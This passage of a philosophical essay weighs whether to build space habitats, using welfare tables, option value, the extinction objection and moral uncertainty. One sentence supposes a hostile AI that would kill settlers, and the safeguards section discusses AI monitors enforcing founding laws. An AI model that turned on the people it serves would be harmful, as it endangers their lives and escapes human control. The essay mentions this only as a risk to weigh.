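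An authority devoted only to preventing suffering would be especially dangerous. One of Torres's scenarios is a colony of extreme negative utilitarians who decide to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. A less extreme government could also be frightening. If it aimed to ensure that nobody ever had a terrible life, it would have to guard against families, illnesses and accidents as well as tyrants, and reaching 7 in 10 billion would require watching every home.

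Preventing mass cruelty takes much less power. Inspectors could visit prisons and hospitals, publish what they found and help people leave, without governing anyone. In Europe, a committee of the Council of Europe has had a legal right to enter places of detention in member states since around 1990, and has used it to visit them. It cannot punish a government, and in 2025 Russia passed a law to withdraw from its treaty, so the governments that most need inspection may be the ones that withdraw. Weak inspection would prevent less cruelty than a strong central government, but if a tyrant took over the inspectorate, the habitats would lose only a warning system.

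### What people may refuse

Even benign remedies raise the question of consent. Pearce wants to end only involuntary suffering, so an adult settler could refuse painkillers, live in a monastery or keep the ordinary capacity for grief. A habitat where every adult had chosen hardship would still meet this goal, provided they could change their minds and leave.

Children do not choose the habitat they are born into. Courts in many countries already let doctors give a child a life-saving blood transfusion against the parents' religious objections, and the same reasoning would cover a child in agony whose parents refused morphine. It is less clear that parents must use gene editing to protect a child from ordinary sadness, particularly while the methods are risky. The method also matters, because editing an embryo plausibly changes how well the same child's life will go, so that child could later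 complain that the parents had refused. If the parents declined to choose between embryos, no child could complain, since a different choice would have produced someone else. An authority could still think the parents' refusal made the world worse, but it would not be overriding them for the sake of any particular child.

The founders' consent does not cover their descendants either, because nobody born in the habitat agreed to its location, its rules or the lack of a way out. The nearest substitute for consent is a real chance to leave on reaching adulthood, which habitats around other stars could not offer.

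Ćirković objects to any attempt to decide such things for others. Responding to Kovic's worry about "reactionary colonies", he calls it arrogant to lecture people centuries or millennia from now on the basis of present-day ideology. He is right about marriage customs or forms of worship that adults freely accept. His objection is much weaker against rules that forbid torture, because the people those rules protect are also our descendants and have views of their own.

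### Which rules could settlers take with them

Alexander Hamilton, in a passage that Crawford quotes, wrote that people should frame constitutions for "remote futurity" as well as for present needs. People on Earth may have no say in a distant habitat after its founders leave. The founders could set up several kinds of safeguard before departure, but some would be much easier to undo than others.

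| Safeguard | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|
| No livestock or wild animals on board | Bringing animals, eggs or embryos from elsewhere |
| Many separate air plants, and ships for everyone | Seizing or dismantling them, which takes time and many people |
| A charter that guarantees inspection and the right to leave | A vote, a coup or simple neglect |
| AI monitors that enforce the founding laws | Tampering with them, or a fault in their design |

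Charters are the weakest in the long run. If each generation has a 98 per cent chance of keeping a rule, the rule has a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of surviving 40 generations, or about a thousand years. More than half of a thousand habitats would have dropped it by then. AI monitors might not abandon the rule in this way, but they would hold power over everyone on board, and if they were identical, any flaw in them would be present in every habitat.

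The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a starting point for overseeing habitats. Under it, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people in them, and must supervise what its companies do in space. Stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies must be open to representatives of other states on a reciprocal basis. That rule does not cover habitats floating in open space, the kind O'Neill wanted to build. Any state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice. Governments would give up little by extending the right of inspection to open-space habitats now, while none exist and no government has anything inside one to hide.

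## Comparing expansion with the alternatives

Until someone builds a habitat, people can still choose whether and when to build. They have four options for the thousand sample habitats. They could build none of them. They could build them now, with 100 miserable inhabitants in each. They could build them with suffering eliminated, so that all billion inhabitants are at +50, although nobody knows how to do this yet. Or they could wait until it is possible and then build.

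Waiting is risky because a war, a plague or a loss of interest could mean nobody ever builds. The table uses a 10 per cent chance of this. Its figures are in billions of units of welfare, and its weights apply to suffering.

| View | Never build | Build now | Build with suffering eliminated | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, weight 1 | 0 | 49.895 | 50 | 45 |
| Total view, weight 100 | 0 | 39.995 | 50 | 45 |
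| Total view, weight 1,000 | 0 | −50.005 | 50 | 45 |
| Asymmetry about new lives | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexical threshold view | Neutral | Bad | Good | Good, if the cure never fails |

On every view in the table, building with suffering eliminated is at least as good as any other option. The views disagree about what to do while suffering can't be eliminated. At a weight of 1, people should build now. At 100, they should wait. At 1,000, they should also wait, but never building is better than building now. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has no preference between waiting and never building.

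### What waiting is worth

At a weight of 1, eliminating the suffering adds 0.105 billion units, or about 0.2 per cent. Waiting is therefore better than building now only if the chance of losing the expansion is below 0.21 per cent. This limit rises by 0.2 percentage points for each extra unit of weight. The last column below assumes that each year of waiting carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the expansion for good.

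| Weight of suffering | Largest chance of loss worth accepting | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2 years |
| 10 | 2.0% | 20 years |
| 100 | 20% | 223 years |
| Above 500 | Any | Any |

Only losses that building now would prevent count towards the limit. A plague on Earth counts because the habitats would survive it, but a hostile AI that would also kill the settlers does not.

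Waiting also uses up some of the time available. If the habitats could last until a fixed date 10,000 years away, a planner who gives suffering a weight of 1 should accept a delay of at most 21 years. If they could last a billion years, the limit is about two million years. Bostrom's point about the small loss from delay therefore also applies to waiting for a cure for suffering, provided the wait is safe.

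These limits are low because the example counts each life as a single net figure. If each fortunate life had the earlier mix of 60 good units and 10 bad, a cure that removed only the bad would put everyone at +60. Accepting a 17 per cent chance of losing the expansion would then be worthwhile, even at a weight of 1.

Waiting could also allow people to design better governments. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a tyrant reduces all billion inhabitants to −1,000, building now is worth about 39.4 billion at a weight of 1. Waiting would be worthwhile if it removed both this danger and the ordinary misery, and carried at most a 21 per cent chance of loss. Nearly all of the benefit would come from preventing the tyranny.

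The builders might also lose patience and go ahead without the cure. At a weight of 1,000, waiting is still better than a permanent ban as long as the chance of their doing so is below about one half. On the strictest form of the lexical threshold view, any chance is too high. On this view the project's value depends on eliminating the worst suffering, and the cure would have to work for every one of a billion people, because a single failure would make the whole project bad. A strict supporter should therefore prefer never to build, unless the habitats would prevent enough extreme suffering elsewhere.

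People could also build one habitat now and leave the rest for later. At a weight of 1,000, one sample habitat produces a net loss of about 50 million units, while a thousand habitats without suffering are worth 50 billion. Building the first would be justified if it raised the chance of eventually building the thousand by more than 0.1 percentage points, for instance by preserving the necessary skills.

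### Leaving the decision to later people

If people today are unsure whether expansion would be good, they could leave the choice to descendants who know more. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value. Staying on Earth for now has option value because people can still expand later, whereas they may be unable to call settlers back. Survival has option value too, because extinction would end the choice.

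Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument but think it adds little to the case for preventing extinction. For the option to stop to be useful, future people would need to judge the effects of expansion better than people can now, or have better values, and then act on their conclusions against strong economic incentives. They would also need enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to leave. If people who met all these conditions did settle space, they would probably do so fairly decently. The worst futures are more likely to have indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not use the option to stop. In a model where the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07.

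Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the habitats would contain 100 billion more units of suffering than happiness, and a 90 per cent chance that they would contain 50 billion more units of happiness than suffering. Building without learning anything more has an expected value of 45 − 10 = 35 billion. If the whole danger came from something that careful people could discover in time, such as an unforeseen effect of low gravity on the brain, they would cancel the bad project and the expected value would rise to 45 billion. If four-fifths of the danger came from cruel rulers who would build anyway, it would rise only to 37 billion.

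The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects statements of this objection and also quotes two other researchers. Lukas Gloor argues that a future run by thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course has already avoided most of what one might fear. He still thinks option value makes survival noticeably more important, partly because later discoveries could change which risks seem worst. Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if settlers leave before humanity has thought carefully about its values, the distances between them could prevent them from acting together on whatever they later conclude.

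A commenter on the post adds that even a reflective humanity might choose badly, for example by accepting terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness or by valuing harsh retribution. This gives someone with unusual values a good reason not to rely on future generations, but it doesn't show whose values are mistaken. Tomasik distrusts option value for similar reasons, but still thinks that waiting and learning more could plausibly bring gains large enough to compensate those who lose by it.

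The case for waiting before settling distant stars is stronger than the case for trusting later people in general. It requires only that later people be somewhat better placed to decide than people today, even if they are not wise, and that expanding be harder to reverse than waiting.

### Whether rejecting the habitats means welcoming extinction

On the survey-based estimates, people alive today have at most about 140 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, compared with 500 in the sample habitat. If the habitat would contain too much suffering to be worth creating, it might seem that the human race should not continue either.

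R. N. Smart raised this objection in his 1958 note *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Since people would certainly suffer if they lived on, a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have to use it. Ord makes the same objection and adds that a thorough negative utilitarian would support even a violent end, because it would cause far less suffering than it prevented.

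The philosopher Roger Crisp came close to accepting the conclusion without being a negative utilitarian. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, published in the New Statesman in 2021, he asks whether you should deflect a huge asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth. Like Bergman, he considers whether one person would choose to live through every experience in an outcome, a test he takes from C. I. Lewis. Crisp would not choose to live through everything that will happen if life goes on. He also thinks it reasonable to believe that nothing could make up for an hour of torture by electric shock, and if that is right, letting the asteroid hit would be best. He claims only that extinction might be good and that philosophers should study the question more.

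Most people who favour reducing suffering reject any attempt to cause extinction, partly because it would probably fail or make things worse. Knutsson points out in the journal *Inquiry* that if only humans died, wild animals would multiply and nobody would be left to help them. Creatures that suffer might evolve again, or aliens might settle the region instead. He also notes considerations on the other side, such as that humans would no longer spread suffering into space. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* adds that nobody could plan the end of all sentient life painlessly, because even contemplating it would cause distress. These are strong reasons against trying, but they do not refute Smart's argument, because he stipulated a weapon that works.

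Knutsson mainly argues that the objection gives no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Suppose all million people in a habitat are at +50 and nobody suffers. A ruler could kill them painlessly and replace them with a million different people at +51. If there are no other effects, this is right on the total view because it adds a million units. A negative utilitarian would leave the inhabitants alone, because there is no suffering to prevent. In the sample habitat, killing could be right under both theories, since replacing everyone with a population at +50 could add 105,000 units on the classical view.

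Knutsson thinks the classical utilitarian's version is worse. People sometimes accept killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down a suffering animal, but hardly anyone accepts killing to make room for somebody happier. In the online debate *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one commenter replied that such a killing would be monomaniacal and overconfident, and that convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance never to do it. Knutsson answered with the case of a totalitarian leader who already dominates everyone on Earth and has the technology to replace them. A negative utilitarian can also commit in advance never to kill in this way, so the commitment does not favour either theory.

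Knutsson's parallel works well against critics who are utilitarians themselves, but it is no defence against someone who rejects both theories because they think killing everyone is wrong on any of these grounds.

Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds a related problem for people who believe the long future is valuable. He accepts their view of which outcomes are better, but argues that they should give extra weight to the worst cases when they choose under risk. At a weight of 1, the habitats with a 1 per cent chance of tyranny have an expected value of 39.4 billion. If a cautious chooser treats the worst 1 per cent of cases as if they had a 5 per cent chance, the value falls to −2.6 billion, and an empty future looks better. Caution alone can therefore lead someone to this unwelcome conclusion, even if they give suffering no special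 moral weight.

### Why a better outcome need not be a duty

The extinction objection assumes that people must bring about whatever outcome is best. Someone can believe that the end of humanity would leave less suffering and still believe that nobody may kill to achieve it. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply to Ord, Vinding points out that philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld combine an asymmetry between happiness and suffering with other values that forbid destroying the world.

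Another option is to change the theory of what is bad. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes minimising frustrated needs rather than suffering. These include the need for autonomy as well as the need not to suffer, so killing people who want to live would count as a harm even if it were painless.

Vinding explains the difference between killing and not creating in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). He once reasoned that if death is tragic because it means less sentient life, failing to create somebody must be tragic too. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and thwarted preferences it involves. Destroying a habitat would thwart the preferences of the million people living in it. Never building it would thwart no one's, because people have no preferences about their own lives before they exist.

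This reply depends on counting a thwarted preference as bad even when the person who held it feels nothing, which a strict hedonist would not do. If thwarted preferences do count, the extinction objection is much weaker against refusing to build a habitat than against destroying people who already exist, because most of the people who would have lived in the habitat never exist and so have no plans to interrupt.

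### Reasons to keep humanity going that do not depend on welfare

Many people want humanity to survive for reasons other than the happiness of future people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone alive will live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. He thinks many things people now care about, such as research on cures that would take generations, would come to seem pointless. If he is right, people today rely on the existence of later generations they will never meet.

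The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable for its own sake. On his view, this gives people a reason to ensure that humanity continues, but not to make it as large as possible. *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, published in Gulf News, asks whether valuable human practices such as philosophy justify our survival despite the harm people do to other animals.

These reasons may have to be weighed against suffering, and someone who thinks no good can outweigh torture will not find them sufficient. But they support survival much more than growth, which explains how one can oppose extinction without favouring a thousand habitats. Having successors would satisfy Scheffler's concerns, even without a billion extra people in space. A few settlements might be justified as insurance if Earth is in danger, but each one after that adds little to the chance that humanity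 will continue.

### Choosing when one is unsure which view is right

Few people are certain about population ethics or how much weight to give suffering. One approach is to give each view a probability, then choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. But the views have no shared unit of value, and different ways of setting one can reverse the answer.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with three utilitarian views, giving each a one-third chance of being right. Moorhouse and MacAskill score four futures on each view, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

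| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Value has upper and lower limits | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Value has only an upper limit | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

They then compare two plans. A cautious plan has a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia, treated in these calculations as the worst feasible future.

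If the scores in the table can be averaged as they stand, the cautious plan is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Almost all of the loss comes from the single score of −10,000. But the view without limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, since neither limits how bad it can be. Putting them on the same scale means multiplying every score on the unlimited view by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on that view, and the averages become about 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one, which reverses the ranking without anyone changing their mind about the three views.

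A third method, variance normalisation, rescales each view so that typical differences between futures are equally large on all of them. With this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two plans nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. They are sceptical of any method that fixes the scale by the best or worst feasible future. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under such a method, that discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence on everyday choices to less than a billionth of its previous level, which seems absurd.

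The same problem arises with the habitats. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that suffering has a weight of 1,000 and 40 per cent confident that it has a weight of 1. They could assume that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views, or that a unit of suffering does. They could also put the views on the same scale by scoring each view's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. As before, waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the expansion.

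| What the two views share | Never build | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a unit of happiness (billions) | 0 | −10.0 | 45.0 |
| The badness of a unit of suffering (billions) | 0 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| The distance between best and worst options | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Building now is a disaster if the views are compared using a shared unit of happiness, but it is the best choice if they are compared using a shared unit of suffering. With a shared unit of suffering, happiness is almost worthless under the view that gives suffering the higher weight, so very little is at stake in the habitats under that view. Someone would then have to be 99.9 per cent confident in the higher weight before building now became worse than never building, whereas 50 per cent confidence is enough with a shared unit of happiness.

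There is a case for both scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison of the views that agree about bads supports the shared unit of suffering. Someone who gives suffering a high weight could reply that their view is that suffering matters more than classical utilitarians think, not that happiness matters less. Nobody has found a neutral way to choose between the scales. Lexical views make the choice harder, because a view on which one tortured life outweighs everything else will dominate the average at any probability above zero, unless some method limits its influence.

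In this example, waiting is the best option on two of the three scales and only about a tenth worse than building now on the third. Doing well on all three is a better reason to wait than any single average, although it depends on the chance of loss staying modest.

### A bargain between builders and opponents

People with different values can also bargain without settling who is right. Tomasik expects expansion to increase suffering, but advises people who share his priorities not to fight it, because those who develop the technology will probably end up with most of the power, and many of them will want to settle space. He would accept expansion in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He recommends cooperating first and stopping only if the other side gives nothing in return, a strategy that did well in computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

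Both sides could gain from a compromise. Suppose that opponents who fought the thousand habitats would have a 2 per cent chance of stopping them. The expected suffering would be 98 million units, and the project's expected value to supporters of the total view would be 48.9 billion. Now suppose the opponents agree not to fight, and in return the builders give up ten habitats and spend the savings on treating half of the miserable people in the other 990. Suffering falls to 49.5 million units, and the project's value rises to 49.4 billion because the builders no longer risk getting nothing.

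Someone who holds the lexical threshold view gives up a small chance that nobody will suffer, but can expect about half as many people to have terrible lives. Enforcement is the harder problem, so instead of a pledge, opponents would do better to ask for the safeguards that are hardest to undo after departure.

Cooperation also helps answer the extinction objection. People known to respect others' wish to go on living are more likely to find allies for reducing suffering, while anyone who seemed willing to end the world would discredit the cause.

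### Improving the future before enlarging it

The views agree on more in practice than their verdicts on the habitats suggest. Removing the 1 per cent chance of a tyranny over all the habitats is worth about 10.5 billion units at a weight of 1, a hundred times as much as curing everyone in the planned outcome. It is worth still more at higher weights, and it also matters on the asymmetry and the lexical threshold view. Someone who wants to build the habitats now and someone who hopes nobody ever builds them can both support work against cruel government, and both would prefer a cure to none.

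Optimists about the future offer another argument for improving it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century (Surviving) from the value of the future if it does (Flourishing). He gives the example of an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a future worth 10 per cent of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

- Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent, a gain of 2 per cent.
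- Making the future as good as possible would add 90 per cent to its value, with an 80 per cent chance of being there to enjoy it, a gain of 72 per cent.

In MacAskill's example, making the future as good as possible would gain 36 times as much as removing the whole risk of not surviving. Raising the future's value from 10 to 12.5 per cent of its potential would match the gain from removing that risk. He adds that a world that narrowly escaped extinction is more likely to be badly run, so saving it is less valuable than it seems. He thinks fewer people work on improving the future than on survival, but that the future's quality may be harder to influence, so he gives the two similar priority.

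This argument favours quality over mere survival, but it does not favour staying small. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that, on the total view, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Someone who accepted both the total view and MacAskill's reasoning would want to improve civilisation and then expand it enormously.

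MacAskill is mainly interested in making good futures better. He suspects that this is usually a higher priority than preventing suffering catastrophes, though he is far from certain. He thinks that under moral uncertainty, suffering should probably get between 4 and 10 times the weight of happiness. If that weight applies to whole lives, the sample habitat is clearly good, and waiting for a cure is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the expansion is below about 1 or 2 per cent. If it applies to experiences, the habitat is good at weights below about 6 and bad at weights above that, so the verdict changes within MacAskill's range.

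Critics have complained that the series leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. One of its models calculates the value of the future by multiplying several factors, each between 0 and 1. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls this a major mistake, because a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife or punished wrongdoers excessively could easily have negative value. Increasing humanity's power might then do harm. If one of five such factors could instead range from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely, half of all futures would have negative value and the average value would be zero.

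Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unimportant or very unlikely. Including them changes the value of survival more than the value of improving the future. If the average surviving future were worth −10 per cent instead of +10, guaranteeing survival would lower expected value by 2 percentage points, while making the future as good as possible would raise it by 88. The critics' point strengthens the case for improving the future before enlarging it, and weakens the assumption that survival is good in itself.

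The more damaging criticism is that nobody may know how to improve the distant future. The same critic notes that a space treaty signed now could block a better one later. In the discussion thread, another commenter accepts that the best futures are a narrow target, but argues that people who will probably miss it should focus on making their present society reliably better. Reducing the worst forms of suffering fits this aim, since it is useful now and does not require knowing what an ideal civilisation would be like.

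People who agree on what to do first may still disagree about what to do if a cure never comes. In that case, people should build anyway at a weight of 1, but not at a weight of 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that on some suffering-focused and environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. On views that value flourishing planets, they add, doing so would waste most of what humanity could achieve. The two sides could agree to leave some star systems empty, but they would have to settle which ones before the first ships arrived.
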